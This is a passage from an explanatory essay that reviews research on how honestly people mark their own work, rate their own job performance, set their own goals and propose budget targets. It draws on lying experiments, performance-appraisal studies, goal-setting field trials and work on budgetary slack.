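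Later experiments tested reporting alone, using tasks that required no skill. In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had people roll a die in private and paid them one Swiss franc for each point they reported, except that a 6 paid nothing. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers could compare the reports with what fair dice would produce. They estimated that about 39% of people were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the rest lied by less than they could, for example by claiming a 4.

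*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. With Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's payments, honest claims would average 2.5 francs and the highest possible claim would be 5, so people who gave up three-quarters of the gain would claim about 3.1 francs on average.

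Abeler and colleagues tested a range of explanations and concluded that people want to be honest and also want others to see them as honest. The second motive explains why liars stop short of the limit. Suppose the value of a claim, in francs, is the payment, minus 1 if the claim is a lie, minus 4 times the share of liars among the people who make that claim. Suppose too that half of those who claim five francs are lying, a fifth of those who claim four, and nobody who claims less. Someone who rolled a 1 can then do the following:

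- Tell the truth, which is worth 1.
- Claim five francs, which is worth 5 − 1 − (4 × 0.5) = 2.
- Claim four francs, which is worth 4 − 1 − (4 × 0.2) = 2.2.

The smaller lie is the best choice, because the extra franc from the biggest claim isn't worth the added suspicion. Someone who rolled a 3 does best by telling the truth, which is worth 3.

Marking one's own work differs from reporting a die roll because a student may honestly not know what the work deserves. In the matrix task, the experiment closest to self-marking, participants look for pairs of numbers that add up to ten in a series of grids, count how many they found, and are paid for the number they report. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments, including matrix tasks and die rolls. A similar share of people lied in both, but those who lied about dice exaggerated considerably more.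 One possible reason is that anyone can roll the best number, while a claim to have solved every grid in a few minutes is hard to believe. A claim to a 10 would also be hard to believe from a student whose essays usually earn a 6.

These experiments are a limited guide to classrooms. Gerlach and colleagues found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish some results more than others, and found more dishonesty in laboratories than in the field. Abeler and colleagues found that larger payments made little difference to how much people lied, while Gerlach and colleagues list the size of the reward among the things that matter. Neither meta-analysis shows what students would do if a self-mark decided their entry to medical school. Schools that mark their own pupils' exams face a different temptation, because the marker gains from someone else's result.

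Classrooms also differ from the die experiments because the teacher knows whose mark is whose. Abeler and colleagues found that people lied less when the experimenter could see the true outcome, even though lying still earned them more money. In Emerson's course, students had to explain their final grades in a video for her. One wrote afterwards that knowing they would have to justify the grade was one reason they put in more effort.

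## How generously do employees rate their own performance?

Employees rate their own performance more generously than students mark their own work, even though in most firms they know their manager will read the rating. Their ratings are also a worse guide to who did better. Heidemeier and Moser pooled 128 samples in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009). In the Western samples, which covered 35,417 people, employees rated themselves higher than their supervisors did by d = 0.32. León and colleagues' figure for students was 0.206. Employees' and supervisors' ratings had a correlation of 0.22 across 115 samples and 37,752 people, half the students' 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, self-ratings would put a random pair of employees in the supervisor's order about 57% of the time, compared with 65% for students and 50% for a coin toss.

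One likely reason is that a student marks a single piece of work, often with the teacher's criteria to hand, while an employee and a supervisor must each sum up a year, of which the supervisor saw only part. Summing up a year is harder when the qualities being rated are vague. Fisher and Russ (1986), in *Self and Superior Assessment*, describe a study in which the correlation ran from 0.13 to 0.53 depending on what people rated, with the most disagreement about "leadership potential". Heidemeier and Moser found that agreement depended mainly on the kind of position and on whether the comparison used indicators that need no judgement, such as output records.

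Leniency can also be much larger than the average suggests. In another study that Fisher and Russ describe, 65% of lower-level supervisors rated their own performance as outstanding or highly satisfactory, while their superiors put 23% of them in those categories.

### Are supervisors a fair yardstick?

Supervisors make mistakes too, so Heidemeier and Moser also give a correlation of 0.34 that allows for errors in the ratings. Such corrections use reliability, which for ratings usually means the correlation between two judges of the same people. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) put it at 0.52 for pairs of supervisors. To correct for inconsistent judging, meta-analysts divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. Here that gives 0.22/√0.52 = 0.31, an estimate of how closely self-ratings would match the average rating of a very large panel of supervisors. Reaching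 0.34 requires dividing by about 0.65 instead of 0.72 (√0.52), so Heidemeier and Moser must have assumed somewhat more error.

The corrected figure is useful to a psychologist who wants to know how much employees understand about their own work, but less so to a firm that wants to replace the supervisor's rating with the employee's, because no firm has the very large panel.

Heidemeier and Moser also correct their leniency estimate for random errors in the ratings, which raises it from 0.32 to 0.49. These errors spread ratings out, so the same gap in points gives a smaller effect size.

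Unreliable supervisor ratings explain only part of the disagreement. An employee who knew exactly what the large panel would say could still expect a correlation of 0.72 with a single supervisor, more than three times the observed 0.22. Harris and Schaubroeck (1988) also found that colleagues and supervisors agree fairly well, with a corrected correlation of 0.62, while self-ratings correlated at only about 0.35 with either. If supervisors' errors were the main problem, colleagues should have disagreed with them too.

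The employee may still be right, because colleagues and supervisors both judge from outside and may share the same impression of someone's reputation. Fisher and Russ cite several studies in which superiors showed slightly more "halo error" than subordinates. Halo error is the tendency to rate someone highly on everything because they seem good at one thing. A nurse may know that her records are excellent and her teamwork is poor, while her supervisor has only a general impression that she is good.

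Supervisors can be lenient as well as unreliable, particularly when money depends on the rating. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 studies in which researchers varied the purpose of the ratings. Most of the raters were judging other people. Ratings for decisions such as pay and promotion were higher than ratings for research or staff development by d = 0.25, or 0.32 after correction. The corrected effect was larger in the field (0.41) than in laboratories (0.09), and larger when the raters worked in organisations (0.50) than when they were students (0.22).

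Three studies supplied 92% of the 57,775 people, so Jawahar and Williams weighted every study equally to keep the largest from dominating. The effect varied a great deal. Their 95% credibility interval, the range in which they would expect the true effect to fall in different settings, ran from −0.46 to 1.11, so in some workplaces raters may be stricter when pay is at stake. But the average is what one would expect from managers who have to face a disappointed employee and may want to get them a raise.

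Employees' self-ratings are usually compared with their supervisors' ratings, so a lenient supervisor makes employees look less generous to themselves than they are, just as a harsh teacher makes accurate students look lenient. Where ratings decide pay, this comparison therefore probably understates how generously employees rate themselves.

### When employees rate themselves less generously

Mabe and West asked in 1982 when people judge their own abilities accurately. As Fisher and Russ summarise their review, self-ratings agree better with outside measures under three conditions that an employer can arrange:

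- people have experience of rating themselves;
- they know that someone may compare their ratings with objective measures;
- they compare themselves with other people instead of with an absolute standard.

Agreement was also better among people who were more intelligent, had achieved more, or believed they controlled what happened to them. A firm could select for these qualities but can't easily develop them in its employees.

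The second condition is expected checking, the belief that someone may compare a self-rating with independent measures of performance. Farh and Werbel (1985), in *Effects of the Purpose of the Appraisal and Expectation of Validation*, looked for ways to reduce leniency in self-ratings. Their field experiment found that leniency depended on both expected checking and the purpose of the appraisal. Jawahar and Williams list the version published in 1986 among the studies in which ratings rose when they were used for decisions such as pay.

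Employees who expect their ratings to be checked should be less likely to claim more than they believe, but this should have much less effect on people who sincerely overrate themselves. A sales representative who knows that she signed twelve customers has little reason to claim twenty if her manager has the records, but a nurse who thinks her records are excellent will still give herself a 5. Self-ratings should therefore be somewhat lenient even when nothing depends on them, and more lenient when something does.

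Experiments have given this prediction mixed support. In *Examining the impact of impression management context and self-monitoring*, a thesis, participants built models and rated their own performance, once with a reward for high self-ratings and once without. The prediction was that they would be generous both times and more generous for the reward, especially if they tended to adapt their behaviour to an audience. The results gave it only limited support. *Effects of context on the leniency, accuracy, and utility of self-appraisals* (1994), a Virginia Tech thesis, however, found self-appraisals for reward more lenient and less accurate than those for feedback. In *The influence of individual and contextual variables on the rating behaviors*, psychology students rated performance as themselves, a peer, a subordinate or a supervisor, and both the role and the purpose affected their leniency.

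Experiments like these probably understate what happens at work. A student's rating in a laboratory doesn't affect their income, and Jawahar and Williams found that a rating's purpose had less than a quarter as much effect in laboratories as in the field.

*Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* reports the most encouraging result. It tested self-ratings under the conditions that Mabe and West thought most favourable. Employees did not rate themselves leniently, and their ratings converged with their supervisors'. Because the test applied the favourable conditions together, it can't show which of them removed the leniency. Some of the convergence may also be a halo effect, if employees and supervisors both rated from a general impression.

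People can rate their own work more accurately when they know how others have done. Someone who has no idea how many errors other people miss can't easily tell whether they are good at proofreading. Farh and Dobbins, in *Effects of Comparative Performance Information on the Accuracy of Self-Ratings*, had 163 undergraduates proofread articles for half an hour and then rate their own work. Half of them first received information about how others had performed, and their ratings agreed more closely with the supervisors' than the other half's did. The Virginia Tech thesis also found that such information made self-ratings less lenient and more accurate. It mattered little whether people read the information or watched the others work.

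In *Variables affecting leniency, halo and validity of self-appraisal* (1994), cautionary instructions had no effect on leniency, meaning how generously employees rated themselves, but unbalanced scales reduced it. An unbalanced scale has more steps on one side of the middle, for example "poor, average, good, very good, excellent". Some of the reduction may be mechanical, because an employee who wants to say "better than average" can do so without choosing the top of the scale. But the ratings also agreed more closely with those of colleagues and supervisors, so the extra steps must have carried some information.

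Some researchers have tried to avoid lenient self-ratings by asking employees how their supervisor would rate them. Cho, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Too good to be true*, found that these answers are generally not a usable substitute for the supervisor's actual rating. Fisher and Russ had already described two studies that suggest why. In one, employees' guesses fell between their own ratings and their supervisors', so employees knew that their supervisors rated them lower than they rated themselves. In the other, the guesses correlated with the real ratings at only 0.04. Employees may expect a lower rating than they would give themselves without knowing how they will be rated relative to their colleagues.

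### Modesty in Chinese samples

The leniency of d = 0.32 applies to Western samples. Farh, Dobbins and Cheng (1991) found that employees in Taiwan rated their own performance lower than their supervisors did. They called this a modesty bias and linked it to Chinese culture, which discourages people from praising themselves. Yu and Murphy (1993) tested the idea in mainland China and found the usual leniency. Later researchers have looked for explanations in question wording and in differences between Asian countries, and the debate is now less about whether Chinese employees as a whole are modest.

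The Taiwanese result could also come from generous supervisors rather than modest employees, and only an outside measure of performance could show which. Cho and colleagues found that employees' guesses about their supervisor's rating were an especially poor substitute in collectivistic cultures, where people put more weight on the group. That makes it harder to use these guesses to learn what employees think privately.

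In a newer study, *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted*, Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal analysed ratings from 2015 to 2018 at one financial services company with offices in more than 20 countries. Employees and managers used the same five-point scale. In the United States, employees gave themselves 3.59 on average and their managers gave them 3.25, a gap of 0.34. The firm-wide averages imply that employees elsewhere rated themselves about a quarter of a point higher than their managers did. That figure combines Europe and Asia, so it can't settle the argument about Taiwan.

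Data from the same firm show why a gap between self-ratings and managers' ratings is hard to interpret. Black employees in the United States rated themselves 3.41 and received 2.99 from their managers, while white employees rated themselves 3.61 and received 3.29. By the usual measure, the size of this gap, Black employees were more lenient (0.42 against 0.32), although they rated themselves lower. Either their managers were too harsh or the measure reflects real differences in performance. Bohnet and her co-authors had no objective performance data and don't claim to know which.

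Women at the firm rated themselves lower than men did (3.44 against 3.58), and women of colour rated themselves lowest of all. This matters for pay if managers take the self-ratings into account.

### When the manager sees the self-rating

Laboratory experiments suggest that employees' self-assessments influence the ratings their supervisors give them. In *Effects of Self-Appraisal Information, Appraisal Purpose, and Feedback Target* (1998), Shore, Adams and Tashchian had 203 people rate a subordinate's performance on a clerical task after reading either a high or a low self-assessment. Those who read the high self-assessment gave higher ratings. Klimoski and Inks had reported a similar result in 1990. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. People's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen, even if they have good reason to ignore it.

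Employees at the financial services firm normally submit their self-ratings by the end of October, and managers read them before giving their own ratings in November. In 2016 the firm ran short of time and couldn't pass the self-ratings on, which gave Bohnet and colleagues a chance to look for anchoring in the managers' ratings. Employees didn't know that managers wouldn't see their self-ratings when they filled in the form, and their average self-rating was the same as in other years.

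| | Managers saw self-ratings (2015, 2017, 2018) | Managers did not (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Average manager's rating | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Correlation between self-rating and manager's rating | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between manager's rating and the previous year's | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Managers gave slightly lower ratings when they couldn't see the self-ratings, and their ratings agreed less with what employees thought. The changes were statistically significant but small. Managers' average rating fell by 0.03 of a point, a tenth of the usual gap between employees' and managers' ratings.

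The average is a poor test of anchoring here, because the firm encouraged managers to give about 5% of employees a 5, 25% a 4, 45% a 3, 20% a 2 and 5% a 1, which averages 3.05. Managers' ratings averaged 0.17 higher, but they couldn't simply raise everyone who had claimed a high rating. Self-ratings can therefore influence who gets a 4 more easily than how many employees get one.

Comparing individual ratings is more informative, and it also suggests a modest effect. Among employees of the same manager, those who rated themselves one point higher received ratings about 0.47 of a point higher when the manager could see the self-rating, and 0.44 higher when the manager couldn't. After controlling for the previous year's rating, the figures are 0.41 and 0.35. Seeing the self-rating therefore seems to add between 0.03 and 0.06 of a point for each point claimed. Most of the 0.47 must come from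 elsewhere, such as manager and employee having watched the same work all year. An employee at this firm would gain very little by inflating a self-rating by a full point.

These estimates could be too low, because self-ratings could still influence managers in 2016 in other ways. For example, managers had their own ratings from the year before, which they had given after reading that year's self-ratings. The table shows that they relied more on those past ratings when the current self-ratings were missing. This also wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else about 2016 may have changed the ratings.

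Newly hired employees have no past ratings, and managers' ratings of them fell further in 2016, by 0.12 of a point for men and 0.05 for women. Among these new hires, women of colour were rated as highly as their white colleagues, but women of colour across the whole firm still had the lowest ratings. This fits the idea that modest self-ratings had been lowering the ratings managers gave them. But the groups were small, and a full statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. Overall, managers rated employees of colour lower, and hiding the self-ratings did not change that.

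In the Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025), Bohnet says that the firm has since decided to stop sharing self-ratings with managers. She adds that employees can still rate themselves, as long as managers make up their own minds before discussing the self-ratings with them. If the firm does this every year, managers who look up last year's rating will see one that wasn't influenced by a self-rating.

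## How demanding are the goals people set for themselves?

When their pay doesn't depend on the goals they set for themselves, people tend to aim higher than they reach but lower than an employer would ask them to. Strauss's warning that a subordinate may set his goals as low as he can was about managers whose superiors judged them by those goals. People without that pressure tend to aim higher, though their goals don't always make them work harder.

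Most research on goals concerns how they affect performance. Its core finding is that people committed to a specific, difficult goal do better than people told to do their best. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed this finding into goal-setting theory. A typist told to finish 40 pages by Friday, for example, should get through more than one told to type as much as she can.

The finding comes from simple laboratory tasks in which Locke had people solve arithmetic problems, build models from a construction set and make words from anagrams. Latham (2001) recalls coming across these studies when the managers of a pulpwood business asked him how to motivate workers, many of whom had not finished high school. In *Goal Setting and Task Performance*, a review of studies from 1969 onwards, Locke, Shaw and Latham reported that specific, difficult goals led to better performance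 than "do your best" in 90% of the studies in which people had probably accepted the goal. Counting only those studies makes the theory look a little stronger than it is, because the goals people refuse are likely to be the hardest ones.

The same review notes that experimenters had usually assigned the goals. Most of the evidence for the theory therefore shows how people respond to goals set by others, and provides little information about the goals they would set for themselves.

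Economists explain the effect of a goal with no money attached by treating the goal as a reference point. According to *Goal setting and worker motivation* (Goerg, 2015), falling short of a goal hurts more than beating it by the same amount feels good, so people work harder to avoid falling short. This explains why an easy goal does little, since a worker who has already reached it has less reason to hurry.

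### Does it help to take part in setting the goal?

McGregor thought people would work better towards standards they had helped to set. Psychologists tested this with participative goals, which a worker agrees on with a manager or an experimenter. *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance* (Latham, Steele and Saari, 1981) found that people with hard assigned goals outperformed people with easier goals they had helped to set. When the two kinds of goal were equally difficult, performance was the same.

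Miriam Erez, an Israeli psychologist, found the opposite, that people perform better when they have accepted a goal after a group discussion. According to SIOP's *It was science at its best*, she and Latham decided to settle the matter together, with Locke as mediator. Each reviewed the other's studies in detail. The three then designed a series of experiments that both sides accepted as a fair test, and published the results in 1988.

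The disagreement turned out to come from how the experimenters had assigned their goals. Latham had explained the reason for the goal and spoken to people supportively, while Erez had told them the number and little else. In the joint experiments, people given a goal with an explanation were about as committed, and performed about as well, as people who had helped set theirs. Participation had a clear advantage only over being told the goal with little explanation.

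So people can become committed to a goal either by helping to set it or by having a manager explain it properly. But an employer may care about more than output. *The problems with employee performance goals*, an article in W. P. Carey Magazine, describes research by Baer, Welsh and a doctoral student on 153 officers in two American police departments and 132 undergraduates in a laboratory. In both groups, goals set by the organisation led to more anxiety and less enthusiasm than goals people set for themselves, and people with assigned goals were less willing to help others. The laboratory study is stronger evidence, because the police departments may have set different kinds of goals from those the officers chose.

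### What level do people choose?

Locke, Frederick, Buckner and Bobko assigned people goals that ranged from easy to impossible, then let them choose their own for the next trial. People felt very free to choose. They tended to pick a harder goal after an easy one and an easier goal after a hard one, but the assigned goal still strongly influenced the new one.

Suppose people left alone would aim for 10 solutions. Those whose last goal was 4 might now choose 8, and those whose last goal was 16 might choose 12. Both groups would say they chose freely, and both have moved towards 10, but their goals are still four solutions apart.

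This seems to be the anchoring that Bohnet and colleagues looked for in managers' ratings. It may also be a sensible response, because an assigned goal suggests what the experimenter thinks is possible, and someone new to a task has few other clues. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, a firm that lets its staff choose their own goals after years of assigning them will probably get goals close to the old ones.

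People also base their goals on how able they think they are. Goerg describes an experiment at a research library that had to move about 35,000 books. The temporary workers who moved them didn't know they were in a study. Some received a goal from the librarians and others chose one before starting their shift. Both kinds of goal raised output by 15% compared with workers who had none, and a bonus for reaching a self-chosen goal didn't change the workers' speed. But the self-chosen goals varied much more from worker to worker, and so did the output of the workers who chose them.

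Among workers who chose their own goals, output was highest for goals of around 150 books, and about the same at 100 as at 200. This is only weak evidence that 150 was the best goal, because workers who chose 100 may have been slower than those who chose 150. The goals assigned by the librarians are a better test. Demanding ones raised output, and easy ones lowered it below that of workers with no goal. Someone who underrates their ability could lower their output in the same way by choosing an easy goal.

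### When the worker chooses instead of the employer

*Who Should Set the Goals* (Altan, Guney and Uler, 2023) compares the two arrangements directly. In its model, a worker on a flat wage chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which reduces the worker's utility by ½*e*². Output *y* is effort plus a random number between −1 and 1, so the employer, who sees only the output, can't tell how hard the worker tried. The worker gains *a* × *y* from the employer's approval. A goal *g* adds *b* × √(*y* − *g*) if the worker beats it and subtracts *b* × √(*g* − *y*) if the worker misses it.

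Without a goal, the worker tries harder until the burden of another unit of effort equals the approval it brings, which happens at *e* = *a*. With a goal, another unit of effort also brings (*b*/2) × (√(1 + *e* − *g*) + √(1 − *e* + *g*)). The sum of the two roots peaks at 2, when effort equals the goal. An employer who wants as much effort as possible therefore sets the goal at *a* + *b* and gets that much effort. A worker who chooses the goal sets it at zero, because every result looks better next to a lower goal.

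The worker still makes some extra effort with a goal of zero, because bad luck could push output below it. If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, effort is 0.3 without a goal, 0.585 with the worker's own goal and 0.6 with the employer's. In this model, letting workers choose trivial goals makes almost no difference to the employer. For any *a* and *b* that add up to less than 1, effort under the worker's goal is never more than about 13% below effort under the employer's.

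The experiment had 168 participants at a university in Istanbul, half playing workers and half employers. In each of 14 rounds, a worker met a new employer and chose an effort of 0, 6, 12 or 18, which cost 0, 1, 4 or 9 Turkish lira. The computer added a random number between −18 and 18, and the total went to the employer. The employer then sent the worker an emoji, from angry to "bravo". In two of the three groups, either the worker or the employer first set a goal for output between 0 and 36. Nobody earned or lost anything by reaching it.

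| Who set the goal | Average goal | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 5.92 |
| Worker | 14.02 | 5.45 |
| Employer | 23.08 | 8.04 |

Workers did not set the lowest possible goal. Expected output equals effort because the random number averages zero, and the workers' average goal was more than two and a half times the effort they then made. They tried no harder than workers without a goal. Employers set even higher goals, averaging 23, although a worker making the greatest possible effort could expect to produce only 18.

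The model correctly predicted that employers would set higher goals and get more effort, but it greatly underestimated the difference in effort. It predicted that effort would be at most 13% lower under workers' own goals than under employers' goals, and the actual difference was 32%. Altan and colleagues suggest that workers already have an acceptable level of output in mind. If so, asking them to write it down would change nothing. Workers who said they cared more about their image tended to set higher goals, though the correlations were weak (0.19 for how others saw them and 0.15 for how they saw themselves).

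Only about a third of the employers' advantage came from their higher goals. By the paper's estimate, effort rose by 2.57 when the employer set the goal. Of this, 0.92 came from the goals being higher and 1.65 from the employer having set them, though the second part is only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Effort rose with the goal only up to 30, then fell at 36, a level that a worker could reach only with the greatest effort and the luckiest draw.

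This design was unfavourable to self-set goals, because workers on a flat wage only lost money by trying harder. They had no plan of their own that a goal could help them keep, unlike a piece-rate worker who wants to earn more this month.

### From trivial to impossible

*Set a Goal for Yourself* (Min, Chi and colleagues, 2024) models couriers who deliver food for an online platform and set their own goals. In the model, a courier's best goal can be anything from trivial to impossible, depending on how strongly she feels about missing or beating it and how much self-control she needs to keep working.

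A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. A courier finds her first 20 orders of the day easy. Each order after that pays 5 and takes effort that she counts as 3, so in the morning she thinks each extra order is worth 2 to her. By evening she wants to go home, and resisting that wish takes effort that she counts as another 3 per order. The total of 6 is more than the 5 she earns, so without a goal she stops at 20. Half of her days are quiet and offer only 25 orders, and the other half are busy and offer 40. She can't tell in the morning which kind of day it will be.

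Suppose she sets a goal and feels disappointment equal to *m* for each order she falls short. If *m* is at least 1, she keeps working until she reaches the goal, because the 5 plus the disappointment she avoids covers the 6. A goal of 25 gets her five extra orders every day, worth 10. A goal of 40 gets her 20 extra orders on a busy day, worth 40. On a quiet day it gets her five, worth 10, but she misses the goal by 15 orders. The goal of 40 is therefore worth 25 − 7.5*m* on average, which is more than the goal of 25 is worth as long as *m* is below 2.

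| Disappointment per missed order | What a goal does | Best goal |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Nothing, she stops at 20 anyway | Trivial (20 or fewer) |
| Between 1 and 2 | Keeps her working | 40, impossible on quiet days |
| More than 2 | Keeps her working | 25 |

The best goal also depends on how hard she finds it to resist going home. If the strain of resisting were less than 2 per order, she would take every order even without a goal. A goal could then only disappoint her, so a trivial one would be best. If the strain were 5, a goal would work only if the disappointment from each missed order were at least 3, and then she should choose 25. So one courier may set a goal that she often misses because missing it bothers her only a little, while another sets a modest goal because missing it would bother her a great deal. A manager who sees only the two goals would probably conclude that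 the first courier was more ambitious.

Min and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a large food-delivery platform. Some couriers set a nonbinding goal for the number of orders they would complete, and others set one for the revenue they would earn. Both types of goal significantly increased effort, by the same amount. But couriers reached their revenue goals less often because they set them too high. A courier with a month's experience knows roughly how many orders fit into a day, but her revenue also depends on what each order pays, which she can't control.

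Cettolin, Cole and Dalton (2024), in *Improving Workers' Performance in Small Firms*, found large gains at small firms in Ghana whose workers peel cassava by hand. Workers in 315 firms learned to record how many standard bowls they peeled each day. After four weeks, workers in 210 of these firms also learned to set themselves a daily goal, with no extra reward for reaching it.

Workers who set goals peeled 0.82 more bowls a day than those who only kept records, an increase of 16%. About half of the increase came from working 40 minutes longer and half from working faster. Around 50% of the workers tended to miss their goals, about 20% met them exactly and fewer than a third beat them. All three groups, including those who missed their goals, peeled more than they would have without goals.

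The goals raised output by 32% among workers on piece rates but had no detectable effect on workers on a flat wage. This fits the Istanbul experiment, where workers on a flat wage tried no harder with their own goal than without one. Cettolin and colleagues see the difference between the two pay groups as suggestive evidence that goals help people overcome a lack of self-control, since piece-rate workers had apparently been earning less than they wanted to. Competition between colleagues also seems to have increased, though the researchers don't think it explains the whole effect.

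### Students' goals for their own courses

Students who set goals for a course resemble the piece-rate workers because they benefit from their own extra work. But university experiments have had mixed results, and the type of goal seems to explain much of the difference.

Clark, Gill, Prowse and Rush (2020) ran two field experiments with about 4,000 American college students. In one, students set a goal for their grade or score in the course. In the other, they set a goal for how many online practice exams they would complete. The practice exam goals led students to complete more of the exams and do better in the course, while the grade goals had no discernible effect.

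A student can decide to take a practice exam tonight and know by bedtime whether she did. A grade depends on the questions, the marker and many evenings of work, and it arrives too late for her to improve it. She may also misjudge how much work a B takes, since the studies of self-marking found that students are poor judges of where they stand.

Dobronyi, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2019) found that two online goal-setting exercises had no effect on first-year students' grades, credits or return for a second year at a large Canadian university. The trial randomly assigned about 1,400 students to one of the exercises or to a control task. Half of those who did an exercise could also sign up for reminders by email or text message, but the exercises had no effect with or without the reminders. The trial was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations, so noise didn't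 hide a useful effect. The exercises were modelled on earlier psychological studies with promising results, which makes their failure more informative than the failure of an untried idea.

Van Lent and Souverijn (2020) had mentors ask some first-year students to set a grade goal, in meetings that would have taken place anyway. These students did better than students who weren't asked. In another group, mentors also urged students to aim higher if their goal seemed too modest, and the gain disappeared. This suggests that a low self-set goal is not always a timid one, since the student may know something about her other commitments that the mentor doesn't.

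This result also conflicts with Clark and colleagues' finding that grade goals have no effect. Students may feel more committed to a goal after talking with a mentor than after answering a question on a screen, but this is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in country, course and much else.

### When self-set goals are demanding and useful

People need to be able to judge a task to set a realistic goal for it. Couriers set more realistic goals for orders than for revenue, and students gained more reliably from goals for practice exams than from goals for grades. The cassava workers had four weeks of their own records before they set their first goal. Someone who has never done a task has no such basis, and may as easily set a goal far too high as one too low.

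An anchor, or starting figure, can make up for some of this ignorance. An earlier number influenced the choices of Locke, Frederick and Buckner's participants, so a well-chosen anchor should raise the goals of people who would otherwise aim too low. But it has to be close to what the person can do. The library's easy goals reduced output, and when mentors pushed students to aim higher, asking them for a goal no longer helped.

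People need a reason to care about a goal before they commit to it. An explanation of an assigned goal can give them one, and so can a wage that rises with output, but neither helps much if the goal is out of reach. Abel, Harigaya and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Reminders for Self-Set Goals on Productivity*, asked 10,187 volunteer agricultural advisers in Rwanda to set goals and texted some of them reminders. The reminders worked for the middle half of the advisers, ranked by how ambitious their goals were, but not for those with the lowest or highest goals. The goals weren't assigned at random, so the advisers with very high goals may also have been the least attentive to the exercise.

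People also need to know how they are doing while they can still act on it. The Rwandan reminders raised an index of productivity by 0.08 standard deviations when they arrived during the working period, which would move an average adviser from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Because of delays, about half of the advisers due to get a reminder received it after they had finished their work, and it had no effect on them. Keeping records isn't enough on its own. The cassava workers who set goals produced more than the comparison group, which also counted its bowls every day.

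In all of these studies, people who missed a goal lost only their own satisfaction. The cassava workers who fell short on Monday could set the same goal on Tuesday. If a bonus had depended on meeting the goal, many of them would have had good reason to choose a lower one.

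## Why do targets get easier when pay depends on them?

People who set their own targets have a reason to set them low if they earn a bonus for reaching them. Suppose a sales manager expects to sell 100 machines next year, and her sales follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Her director asks her to propose a target, and she will earn a bonus of 10,000 if she reaches it. Her choices look like this.

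| Target she proposes | Chance of reaching it | Bonus she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 90 | 84% | 8,400 |
| 80 | 98% | 9,800 |
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 |

Accountants call the gap between the 100 she expects and the lower figure she proposes budgetary slack. Proposing 100 would cost her about half the bonus. Most of the gain comes from the first ten or twenty machines of slack, and the director would never accept a target of zero. Even a manager who cared only about money would therefore probably propose about 85. The firm then pays a bonus for an ordinary year, and its factory may plan to build too few machines.

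*The impact of people on budgets* (Schiff and Lewin, 1970, reprinted 2019) argued that managers serve their own goals best with a slack budget and will use their influence over the budget to get one. Onsi's 1973 field study supported this. Of the middle managers he sampled, 80% said they bargained for slack, and top managers said they had at least a "ballpark" idea of how much slack there was. The 80% figure is self-reported, so it may be too low.

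Field research by Merchant (1989) suggests that some top managers know about the slack and tolerate it because it helps with coordination, motivation and innovation. Others push back by asking for more than they think is possible. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a company where setting targets this way took half the year. The finance and strategy chiefs started from Wall Street's forecasts and worked backwards to a profit target. The heads of the business units replied with forecasts low enough to be safe but not so low as to infuriate the chief executive. The two sides then haggled over the difference, and the better negotiators got the easier targets.

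Negotiating targets this way puts honest managers at a disadvantage. If the director adds 10% to every proposal because managers usually propose targets that are too low, a manager who expects to reach 100 and says so gets a target of 110, while one who expects 100 but proposes 91 gets a target of about 100.

### Less slack than would pay most

Laboratory experiments remove the haggling. The participant proposes a budget, the "manager" has to accept it, and pay depends on the result. The usual pay rule also rewards slack more steeply than the sales manager's bonus does. In an experiment by Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, accounting students turned numbers into letters using a code, and six correct letters made one unit. Each period paid $1.35 plus five cents for every unit above the student's own budget. A student who could produce 30 units would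 have earned:

- $1.35 with an honest budget of 30;
- $1.65 with a budget of 24, which is 80% of what she could do;
- $2.85 with a budget of 0.

A purely self-interested student would always choose zero. But in an earlier experiment with a similar incentive, Waller (1988) found that people on average set their budgets at 80% of their expected output. Under Stevens's pay rule, that would earn them only a fifth of the extra money available. Two experiments by Chow and colleagues gave similar results.

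Researchers first looked for explanations in risk and private information. Young (1985) found that people who disliked risk built more slack into their targets, which makes sense, since a low target is a kind of insurance. He also expected more slack when the superior didn't know what the subordinate could do, but this made no significant difference. Participants reported more social pressure to be truthful when the superior knew their ability, and those who reported more pressure built in less slack.

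This raised the possibility that people were only embarrassed. In some of the early experiments, the experimenters or other participants counted each person's output, so somebody could see the slack. The experiments also lasted only one to three periods, which may have been too short for people to work out that a budget of zero paid best. Stevens put the task on a computer, kept the results confidential and ran it for five periods with 52 students. Some gave the manager a report of their last output and their new budget, others reported only the budget, and a third group reported nothing.

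Slack was higher than in the earlier experiments, which suggests that embarrassment or inexperience had kept it down in those experiments. But the students still built in much less than the maximum. The less the manager could see, the less the students worried about their reputation, while their ethical concerns stayed the same. Students with stronger reputational or ethical concerns built in less slack.

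Stevens measured most of these concerns in a questionnaire after the task, when a student who had set a high budget might have explained it as a matter of principle. His better evidence comes from a personality questionnaire that the students filled in beforehand. Those who scored higher on ethical responsibility built less slack into their budgets.

All this fits the partial lying that Abeler and colleagues found in the die-rolling experiments. Whether that finding carries over to firms depends on whether managers think of a low proposal as a lie. Jensen believes almost nobody in a corporate budget process does, because colleagues have come to expect low proposals. If he is right, conscience restrains a student in a laboratory more than it restrains a sales manager whose whole department proposes targets 15% below what it can achieve.

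### Holding back to keep next year's target low

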